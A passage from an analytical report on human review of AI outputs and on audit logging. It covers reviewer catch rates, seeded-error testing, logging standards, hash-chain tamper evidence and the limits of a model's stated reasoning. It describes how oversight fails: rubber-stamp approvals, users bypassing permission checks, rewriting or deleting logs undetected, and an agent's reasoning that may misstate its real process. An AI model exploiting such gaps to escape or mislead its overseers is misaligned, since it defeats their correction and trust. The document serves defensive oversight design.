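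That figure leaves out the physicians who were wrong from the start. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw the AI's answer, and in only 31 afterwards, which is 34%. (Some of the others may have rejected the AI's answer and settled on a different wrong one, which an employer might still count as catching the error.)

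The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a steeper fall. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

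The lowest catch rate comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session with one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company was explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, so a low figure helped its case. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. But developers protecting their own files could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

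People can miss errors and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the hidden defects. Many did check the work, but they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it. An organisation will therefore learn very little about how well its reviewers catch errors by asking them.

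In a study of hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI model than a discriminatory one. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone. Others got recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both, and the researchers told them which. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men.

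Yet the professionals often rejected the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Green's conclusion holds here, but making people more sceptical of the model isn't enough, because these professionals rejected plenty of advice without getting any better at rejecting the discriminatory advice.

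### Reviews that worked

Other results contradict the most pessimistic reading of Green. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined samples with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm in only 12 of those. The other 108 do not all count as caught errors, since a pathologist could have made the same mistake without the AI, but the pathologists' performance did not collapse as it did among Dratsch's radiologists.

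*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in dictated medical notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, code written almost entirely by the agent contained security flaws at about 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. The second comparison is weaker evidence because people may give agents different tasks from the ones they work on themselves.

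These reviewers probably did well because they could compare the output with something that didn't come from the AI. A pathologist has the tissue sample and reads such samples for a living. Someone checking a dictated note can usually go back to the recording or remember the visit. The insurer's reviewers can check the output against the plan's text.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Several causes produce the same symptom, a wrong output with an approval on it, and they need different treatment.

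Automation bias changes the judgement of people who know the answer. Dratsch's radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion didn't mislead them, so ignorance doesn't explain their lower accuracy when it did. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes the bias to people skipping their own check when other work competes for their attention. Supporting material can make the bias stronger. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer in the AI's citations kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

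People tend to miss more of what they seldom see, and serious errors are often rare in practice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, raters found potentially serious inventions in 9 of 356 AI-drafted notes and potentially serious omissions in 7. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would meet a potentially serious invention about once every two days. Trials that plant errors in half of the cases may therefore make reviewers look better than they would be at work. In the pathology trial, however, the pathologists coped even though the AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time.

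Alert fatigue comes from the number of requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue might not explain the whole decline, because the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Tired users also stop the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

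There is less direct evidence on time pressure. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* notes that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure, but it didn't test this. Having ample time doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch errors either. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, four times what the insurer allows for a reply, and the bad advice still misled them.

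Some reviewers can't judge the output however long they look at it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of what ought to be there. If the assistant correctly lists the documents for a claim but leaves out the deadline, a reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is true will find no error.

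An AI agent may take a harmful step that leaves no trace in the output people review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning staff of the dangers may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

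### Planting known errors in the queue

An organisation can't take its catch rate from any of these studies, but it can measure it. The most direct way is to put replies it knows are wrong into the review queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

Suppose the insurer adds 20 seeded replies a day to its 2,176 flags. Together they take about an hour to review, and they make up less than 1% of the queue, so they barely change how often reviewers see a mistake. After 30 days the insurer has 600 results. If reviewers caught 480, their catch rate was 80%, give or take about three percentage points.

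The same data give much less precise estimates for individual reviewers. With 600 seeded errors split among 27 reviewers, each reviewer sees only about 22. A reviewer who catches 18 of 22 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 95%, so differences in a monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly be due to chance.

The seeded errors have to resemble real mistakes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, had a language model write contradictions into the papers. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't follow coherently from the surrounding text. A reviewer may notice that such a statement reads oddly without considering whether it is true. The insurer's best source of seeded errors is its own past errors, with names, dates and amounts changed.

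The planted errors also need to vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity, and nearly every AI reviewer it tested found more of the blatant ones than of the subtle ones. Human reviewers are likely to do the same. An insurer that plants only absurd replies ("Your plan covers a holiday in Spain") can report a catch rate near 100% without learning whether its reviewers catch subtle errors. It should report results by difficulty and by type, with omissions as a separate type.

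A seed must never reach a member. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text that the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. The insurer can get the same protection by attaching each seed to a dummy account and having the software discard any seed the reviewer approves. It should tell reviewers about the seeding, because that is fair and they will find out anyway. Knowing may make them more careful, which would bias the measurement slightly upwards but isn't a bad outcome.

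For some decisions, nobody can write a seed with an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased assumes we know what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the employer and the software's maker may disagree about what is fair. The employer can still seed factual mistakes, such as a misread career break, but catching those doesn't show that reviewers would recognise unfair treatment.

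### Second reviews, override rates and time per item

Seeds measure how reviewers handle mistakes that someone thought of in advance. To measure how they handle other mistakes, the insurer can have a second person review a random 5% of flagged replies without seeing the first decision. That is 109 replies a day, nearly enough work for one full-time reviewer.

The overlap between the two reviewers gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that over a month the first reviewers find 80 wrong replies in the shared sample, the second reviewers also find 80, and 64 of these are the same. The second group found 64 of the first group's 80, which suggests a catch rate of 80% and therefore a total of about 100 wrong replies:

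estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (80 × 80) / 64 = 100

The calculation assumes that the two groups miss errors independently of each other. Suppose the sample also contained 50 wrong replies that no reviewer would recognise, perhaps because they all left out the same deadline. The counts would still be 80, 80 and 64, but the true total would be 150 and the true catch rate 53%. Double review therefore gives an upper estimate of the catch rate. It works well for finding careless reviewers but is poor at finding gaps in knowledge that all the reviewers share. Seeded errors written by an outside specialist are useful for finding those gaps.

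Double review also shows when reviewers make a correct reply worse. Seeds can't show this if they are all wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's answer, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the 1,996 ordinary replies in the queue, about 40 members a day would get a worse answer because of the review.

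Override rates are easy to collect, but many people read too much into them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve nearly as many. The seeded commands made the approval rate alarming. A high override rate doesn't prove reviewers are careful either, as the experiment in hiring and lending showed. If the insurer's reviewers change 190 replies a day, the override rate is 8.7% whether 170 of those changes corrected real mistakes or only 70 did.

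People also rewrite drafts that contain no mistake. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the AI's draft. In more than half of those, they kept at most a tenth of its text. In one example, a clinician added sympathy and good wishes as well as different medical advice. The insurer should have reviewers mark whether each change corrected a fact or only the wording, and should count the two separately.

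An override rate is useful for showing change. If it falls from 9% to 4% in a month, either the assistant has improved, the detector is flagging more harmless replies, or the reviewers have stopped reading. The insurer could usually tell which from the catch rate on seeded errors.

Time per item has a similar use. Nobody can compare a reply with two plan clauses in eight seconds, so very short reviews are good evidence that no real check took place. Long reviews prove little, because the reviewer may have been on the phone, or may have spent ten minutes on checks that couldn't find the fault, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. *Over-Reliance & Automation Bias*, a page in an online knowledge base on AI risk, says that a timestamped declaration of review isn't enough and recommends looking for reasoning that goes beyond repeating the AI's output.

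### The combined catch rate

The process stops a wrong high-risk reply only if the detector flags it and a reviewer then catches the error. If the detector flags a share *d* of such replies, and reviewers catch the error in a share *r* of those flagged, the process stops a share *d* × *r* of them.

If a detector flags 90% of wrong high-risk replies and reviewers catch 80% of those flagged, the process stops 72% of the wrong replies. Out of 100, the detector misses 10 and reviewers approve another 18. A company that reported only the detector's 90% would understate its failures by almost two-thirds.

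The 80% catch rate for reviewers is an assumption, and it is higher than the rates measured in most of the experiments. The table keeps the 90% detector but replaces the 80% with rates from the experiments.

| Where the reviewers' rate comes from | Reviewers catch | Stopped, out of 100 | Reviewed and approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in errors after people checked speech-recognition notes | 88% | 79 | 11 |
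| Assumption | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| Chanda and colleagues: physicians who had the right answer before they saw the AI's | 65% | 58 | 32 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced radiologists | 46% | 41 | 49 |
| Chanda and colleagues: all decisions in which the AI was wrong | 34% | 30 | 60 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 18 | 72 |
| Anthropic: testers shown a dangerous command | 14% | 12 | 78 |

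None of the people in these studies were checking an insurer's letters, and the studies didn't all measure quite the same thing. But their results suggest that, with the same detector, the process could stop anywhere from an eighth to four-fifths of the harmful replies, depending on how often reviewers catch the errors. C007 doesn't require anyone to measure that.

The formula also shows where to spend money. If reviewers catch 14%, replacing the 90% detector with a perfect one would raise the number of errors stopped from 12 to 14. Keeping the old detector and getting reviewers to 50% would raise it to 45. A company that hasn't measured *r* may easily buy the wrong improvement, since vendors sell better detectors but not ways to make reviewers more attentive.

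The insurer has to measure *r* on replies that the detector flagged, because reviewers may do better or worse on those it misses. "Stopped" is accurate only for held replies, since the others have already been sent.

The insurer can avoid the multiplication by planting some seeds before the detector instead of in the review queue. If it plants 100 and 72 are rejected or corrected, the whole process caught 72% of them. The misses include any replies that a software fault lost between the two stages.

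### Remedies that researchers have tested

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all worked this way, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors consulted the AI either before or after making their own diagnosis. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. The order may therefore matter less than people expect, but recording a first answer also lets an organisation count how often its reviewers abandon a correct one. To do this, the insurer's reviewers would have to work out the answer to each flagged question from scratch, which would take far more than three minutes.

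Highlighting doubtful outputs has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on the average rating by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or almost nothing. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The light would also be green for any mistake that the three rating models shared.

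Explanations have done badly at protecting reviewers from a model's errors. *AI Consilium* cites one experiment in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased advice and another in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of a biased answer either. When a model makes a mistake, its explanation tends to make the mistake more persuasive. The insurer should therefore show the assistant's explanation of a plan clause only to reviewers who ask for it.

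A second AI can help find errors, particularly if it differs from the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, a type of error that people also find hard to catch, so adding more models may not help catch them. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would add up quickly if every system's objections went to a reviewer.

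In Anthropic's study, the automatic check did far better than the people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Adding human review would therefore have raised the total to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. When requests are frequent, similar and quickly judged, it makes sense to let software decide and have people review only the few that need thought. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they engage when the question is worth their time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

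Giving reviewers feedback is the cheapest remedy and the least tested. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. An insurer that seeds its queue already has this data. It could tell half of its reviewers each week which seeds they missed and why, give the other half no feedback, and compare the groups after a month. With 300 seeds in each group, a difference of ten percentage points would probably show up, but a difference of three would not.

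## Keeping a log from which one output can be reconstructed

If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong replies they see, they approve the other 20%. When a member complains weeks later about one of those replies, the insurer has to find out exactly what the assistant wrote, which documents it used and who checked the reply. To do this, the insurer needs records that its software made at the time. Asking the assistant the same question again can't replace those records, because language models often answer differently the second time and the insurer may have since changed the model, its instructions or the plan documents.

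### What E015 requires

E015 is AIUC-1's mandatory requirement on logging. In AIUC's July 2026 text it has four controls:

- E015.1 (core): record inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata.
- E015.2 (supplemental): record the whole chain of an agent's work, including tool calls and their results, tasks it hands to other agents, human approvals and, where available, the model's reasoning.
- E015.3 (core): store the logs with appropriate retention periods and access controls, and clean sensitive data out of them.
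- E015.4 (supplemental): make the log tamper-evident, so that an investigator can detect changes, gaps and reordering.

The older copy at myctrl.tools has no control for agents, so its E015.2 covers storage and its E015.3 covers integrity. Anyone comparing an early 2026 audit report with a later one should check which numbering each uses.

E015.1 gives examples of what to record but no list of fields, so an insurer could arguably meet it by logging each question, reply and time, without the plan clause the reply was based on. HITRUST's logging requirement is more precise. It lists the exact input, the date and time, the user account, the origin of the request, the exact output and the model version, but not retrieved documents, tool calls or reviewers.

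AIUC-1 requires a log of tool calls under D003, but records of human approvals are optional. A company that logs only what is required can therefore see that its agent closed a customer's account, and with which parameters, but not whether anyone approved it.

Neither standard sets a retention period. E015.3 lets the company decide what is appropriate, and HITRUST refers to the organisation's own policy. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could satisfy both standards and have no record of an output when someone complains about it in the seventh week.

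### The EU and ISO rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including who verified a match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for other high-risk systems.

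Article 12 covers the system's ability to record logs, while other articles require companies to keep them. The EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP.

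Those notes also wrongly present the biometric fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif's proposal for a common log format, states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such rule. A company that relied on either document could build the wrong log.

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the detail. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. prEN 18229-1 is part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

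Checking that a system ran normally requires less information than reconstructing one output. Suppose an employer's recruitment software logs its version, error rates and number of rejections. An authority might well confirm from this log that the approved version was running normally. But an applicant whose career break the software misread couldn't learn what went wrong, because the log contains nothing about that decision.

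CEN's draft sensibly requires the provider to keep logs of any hazard that could cause irreversible harm until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. It also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, which would include a review that nobody carries out. If the insurer's software writes an entry only when a reviewer acts, an investigator who finds no entry can't tell whether nobody reviewed the reply or the record was lost. The software should therefore also write an entry when the target time passes without a review.

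ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote, bases the choice of which events to log on a risk assessment. It acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, says the draft has organisations record mainly error details, how the system handled each error, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit crashes better than the complaints the insurer gets, because a confident reply based on an old document produces no error message.

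| Text | What to record | How long to keep it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, E015 | Inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata; an agent's full chain of work is optional | A period that the company considers appropriate | July 2026 release |
| HITRUST | Six named fields | According to the organisation's policy | Part of every HITRUST assessment that includes AI security |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; named fields only for remote biometric identification | At least six months, subject to data protection law | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
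| prEN 18229-1 | Events that the provider selects by assessing hazards | For irreversible harm, until somebody can identify and attribute it | Draft, open for comment since May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events selected by risk, with error details and context | Long-term storage only for logs that law or regulation requires | Final draft, as of June 2026 |

CEN expects to publish its standard on 30 May 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which gives the standards committee time to finish. If CEN meets that date, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have about six months to adapt their logs before the duties begin.

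ISO/IEC 42001 also has a logging control, A.6.2.8. Under it, the organisation decides in which phases of a system's life it records event logs, according to ISMS.online's *A.6.2.8 AI System Recording of Event Logs*. The auditor can then check whether the organisation kept to its decision.

### A complaint after seven weeks

None of these texts gives a complete list of the fields needed to reconstruct one reply, so the insurer has to write its own. Suppose a member asks on 3 March whether the plan covers a shoulder MRI, and the assistant replies that it covers the scan in full. The scan costs $1,900. Under the insurer's rules, the reply is flagged but not held, so the member receives it at once, and a reviewer approves it the next day.

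The member has the scan on 12 March. On 2 April the insurer refuses the claim because nobody had requested prior authorisation. The member complains on 21 April, seven weeks after the reply. The insurer looks up the record:

| Field | Entry | What the insurer couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Does my plan cover an MRI of my shoulder?", with the two messages before it | Whether the member left out something that changes the answer |
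| Model and prompt version | Exact model release; version 41 of the standing instructions | Which other replies came from the same configuration |
| Retrieved sources | Clause 6.2 on outpatient scans, 2025 edition | Whether the assistant used the wrong document or misread the right one |
| Tool calls | Plan lookup, which returned this member's plan; price lookup, which returned $1,900 | Whether the assistant looked up somebody else's plan |
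| Output | "Yes, your plan covers the scan in full. You don't need to do anything first." | What the member actually read |
| Flag and score | Rule on treatments costing $200 to $5,000; classifier score 0.71 for a promise of cover | Why the software sent the reply without waiting for a reviewer |
| Reviewer | Staff number 118, benefits reviewer | Whether somebody qualified read the reply |
| Decision | Approved after a check against clause 6.2, 2025 edition | Whether the reviewer looked at anything the assistant hadn't used |
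| Final action | Reply sent; no correction or recall | Whether the member ever got a warning |
| Times | Sent 3 March 10:14; opened 4 March 15:20; approved 15:21 | Whether the review came early enough to help |

The assistant found the right member and plan and read its source correctly, but the source was out of date. The 2026 edition of clause 6.2 requires prior authorisation for MRI scans. The insurer had left the 2025 edition in the collection the assistant searches. The reviewer then checked the reply against the same old clause and found that the two matched.

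The insurer should therefore delete the old edition and make the review screen show the current one. Without a log of the retrieved source, it might have concluded that the assistant had made up the answer. Its engineers would then probably have rewritten the assistant's instructions, and the old clause would have kept producing wrong replies.

The times in the log also show that the reviewer approved the reply eight days before the scan. A correct review would have left plenty of time to warn the member, so the insurer doesn't need to hold every reply about scans to prevent this mistake.

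The insurer can also use the log to find other members with the same problem, by searching for every reply since 1 January that relied on the 2025 edition. If it finds 212 replies, and 61 of the members who received them haven't had their treatment yet, it can warn those 61 before they get a bill. This search works only if the software records the edition in a separate field. A web link to "the outpatient clause" would now open the 2026 text, which wouldn't explain the reply.

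The log can't show whether the member would have asked for authorisation if the reply had mentioned it, or whether a colleague gave different advice by phone in the meantime. It also doesn't settle whether the insurer has to pay for the scan, which is a legal question.

The entries come from the chat software, the document search, the detector and the review queue. They need a shared reference number, or somebody will have to match them by time. The systems' clocks also need to agree. If the review queue's clock runs ten minutes slow, a reviewer may appear to have approved a reply before the assistant wrote it. The ISO/IEC draft has developers justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. The insurer could decide that without a working log, the assistant may explain how to fill in a claim form but not what the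 plan covers.

### Hash chains and what they can detect

The record helps settle a dispute only if nobody has changed it since it was written. The reviewer who approved the reply might want to change the entry to "corrected", and so might a manager who expects a lawsuit.

E015.4 suggests protecting logs so that nobody can alter or delete entries, or at least so that others can detect it. One common method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the previous entry:

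hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The chain for the MRI reply might look like this. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March 10:14, reply sent | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March 10:14, flag: treatment between $200 and $5,000 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 4 March 15:21, reviewer 118 approved | a93f | 20d8 |
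| 4 | 4 March 15:22, item closed | 20d8 | e5b4 |

If somebody changes "approved" to "corrected" in entry 3, its hash changes to, say, 9b06. Entry 4 still contains the old hash, 20d8, so a check of the chain fails there. If somebody deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. Swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

AERF (2026), an open format for records of agents' actions, combines such a chain with digital signatures. Its documentation includes a test for auditors in which the checking program rejects a record because one character of an insurance claim number has been changed.

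If a chain is the only protection, somebody with full access to the log can alter it undetected. They can change entry 3 and quickly recalculate every later hash, which leaves a consistent chain. Deleting entries 3 and 4 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain and don't show that more entries existed.

The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the insurer can't change it. Suppose the insurer sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside firm every hour. If anyone rewrites the approval or cuts it off the log after the 16:00 copy on 4 March, the log will no longer match the firm's copy. The entry is unprotected between 15:21 and 16:00, and more frequent copies would shorten that window. The firm receives only the hash and the count, so it learns nothing about the member.

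Signatures help protect the log from an intruder who doesn't have the signing key, but the insurer has that key. AERF's documentation acknowledges that the format doesn't stop an organisation from signing false statements. It recommends independent observation and publishing the chain's hashes outside the organisation.

A chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the review software crashes before it writes entry 3, or an agent deletes records through a database connection that nobody logs, the chain will still pass every check. The insurer can find some of these gaps by comparing the log with a separate system. If the messaging service delivered 100,000 replies in a day and the log contains 99,940, then 60 are missing. A false entry is harder to find. If a colleague used reviewer 118's login, the log will contain the wrong name and the chain will still pass.

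The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft circulated by the body that develops the internet's technical standards, states that existing audit systems often capture isolated events but don't consistently record which agent delegated a task to which, what the user wanted, or how permissions changed. An investigator can therefore be unable to connect the steps even when each program's log is complete.

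Logs must lie outside the agent's reach, so that it can't change or delete entries or switch off the recording.

### TRACE

Even an unaltered log contains only what the insurer's software wrote into it. If somebody had switched off part of the detector on 3 March, the software might still have recorded the usual version number.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification meant to give outsiders better evidence of what was running. It is unrelated to the classifier benchmark also called TRACE. OPAQUE, a security company, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would take over the specification's governance.

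TRACE uses hardware attestation, in which the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator can't copy. An outsider who trusts the chip maker can then check which software was running without trusting the company that ran it. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that TRACE also uses an AMD technology that encrypts a running program's memory so the cloud provider's administrators can't read it.

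Under TRACE, each agent run produces a Trust Record. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), the record identifies the model, the environment it ran in, the classification of the data and the governance rules that should have applied. Poireault also lists the tools the agent used. TRACE builds on six existing standards, so companies that already use some of them have less to add.

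This would give the insurer good evidence that the approved model and detector were running on 3 March. It wouldn't have prevented or explained the complaint, because the approved software was running normally when it retrieved the wrong edition. The insurer would still need the fields in its own record.

It is too early to say how widely companies will use TRACE. Its reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after its introduction in June, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so a small number of companies could account for these downloads.

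### Execution records and the model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can seem like the best record of why an agent did something, and the Financial Stability Board's consultation report suggested logging it in several places.

AIUC argued against relying on the reasoning a model displays. According to the report's own annex, this reasoning may not match the steps that led to the model's answer, so it can give readers false confidence about the cause. Storing it also creates risks to privacy, security, legal privilege and trade secrets. AIUC instead recommended keeping execution records: inputs and outputs, retrieved content, tool calls and their results, the permissions the agent used, policy check results, human approvals and overrides, and the resulting actions. It would allow summaries of the model's reasoning as a supplement, but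 only as "unverified explanations".

Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, argues in *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* for recording both an agent's tool calls and its reasoning. In its example, investigators can't work out why an agent used a sensitive tool because the organisation logged the agent's tool calls but not its reasoning. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format that stores messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events together and signs them. The signature would show that nobody had altered the reasoning since it was signed, but the reasoning could still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

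In the MRI case, the reasoning might contain the sentence "The 2026 edition has no clause on scans, so I will use the 2025 one." The insurer could use this as a lead and check whether the search had failed to return the 2026 clause. It might then discover a second fault that it couldn't have found from the list of retrieved documents alone.

Suppose the reasoning contained "I have checked the current edition", but the search log shows that the assistant retrieved only the old one. The insurer should rely on the search log, because the software recorded the search as it happened. The model generated the claim in its reasoning, which can be wrong like any other output.

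AIUC is right about which record should decide a dispute, but the insurer can still keep the reasoning traces, which AIUC-1 itself lists among the examples in E015.2. It could store them separately, label them as unverified, let fewer people read them and delete them sooner. Its investigators should be able to understand every important action without them, partly because some model vendors don't provide the full reasoning.

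### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a reply contains a lot of private information. The insurer's members mention illnesses, pregnancies and unpaid bills, and the log keeps their exact words.

The standards call for both keeping and removing detail in logs. HITRUST requires organisations to log the exact input and output, but also to sanitise their logs. A006, AIUC-1's requirement on personal data, suggests removing personal identifiers from prompts and outputs before storage. If the insurer removed every identifier, it couldn't find the conversation when the member complained.

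Replacing names and member numbers with codes solves much of this problem. The insurer keeps the list that links codes to people in a separate system, and only staff who handle complaints can use it. Nobody needs passwords or access keys to reconstruct a reply, so the software can delete them before it stores anything, as AIUC-1 suggests under A008. The insurer should also test its masking rules on real records, because a rule that masks every long number may also remove the price or the claim reference.

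A tamper-evident log makes deletion difficult. E015.4 gives the example of records that nobody can delete, while E015.3 calls for retention periods. The insurer can meet both by keeping the text outside the chain and storing in the chain only a hash computed from the text and a random number. When the retention period ends, the insurer deletes the text and the random number, and the chain still passes its checks. If the hash were computed from the text alone, somebody could guess a short text such as "I'm pregnant", hash it and look for a match.

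A hash can't replace the text of an output while the insurer still needs that text. AERF's format stores the output only as an optional hash. If the insurer still had the random number on file, it could use the hash to confirm that the text in a member's screenshot was genuine, but it couldn't recover the reply if the member had no screenshot.

Storage costs are a minor obstacle. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, 100,000 replies a day produce 2 gigabytes of records daily, or about 365 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A better reason to keep records only briefly is that deleting them limits how much a thief could steal.

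Keeping records for six months would have been enough for the complaint on 21 April, but not for every dispute about the same reply. If the plan gives members 180 days to appeal against a refused claim, and the insurer refused this claim on 2 April, the member could appeal until 29 September. A log that kept records for exactly six months would have deleted the record of the reply on 3 September. A year would be safer for replies about cover.

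It is better to set the retention period by a reply's subject than by whether the detector flagged it, with a year for anything about cover or treatment and perhaps three months for help with forms. The detector misses some high-risk replies, and nobody reviews those before a member complains. If the insurer kept flagged replies for a year and deleted the rest after a month, it would delete the records of its worst failures first.

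European companies have less freedom to choose a long retention period because data protection law requires them to keep personal data no longer than necessary. VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft takes a similar position on long-term storage. A company would struggle to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case somebody complains, but it could easily explain a period tied to an appeal deadline.

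When a complaint arrives, the insurer has to suspend deletion of the conversation, the review record and the edition of the plan that the assistant used. AIUC-1 includes preserving evidence in its core controls for security breaches (E001). E002, which covers harmful outputs, and E003, which covers invented facts that cost customers money, have no such control, so the insurer has to add this step itself.

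## Disclosing that AI produced the output, and who answers for it

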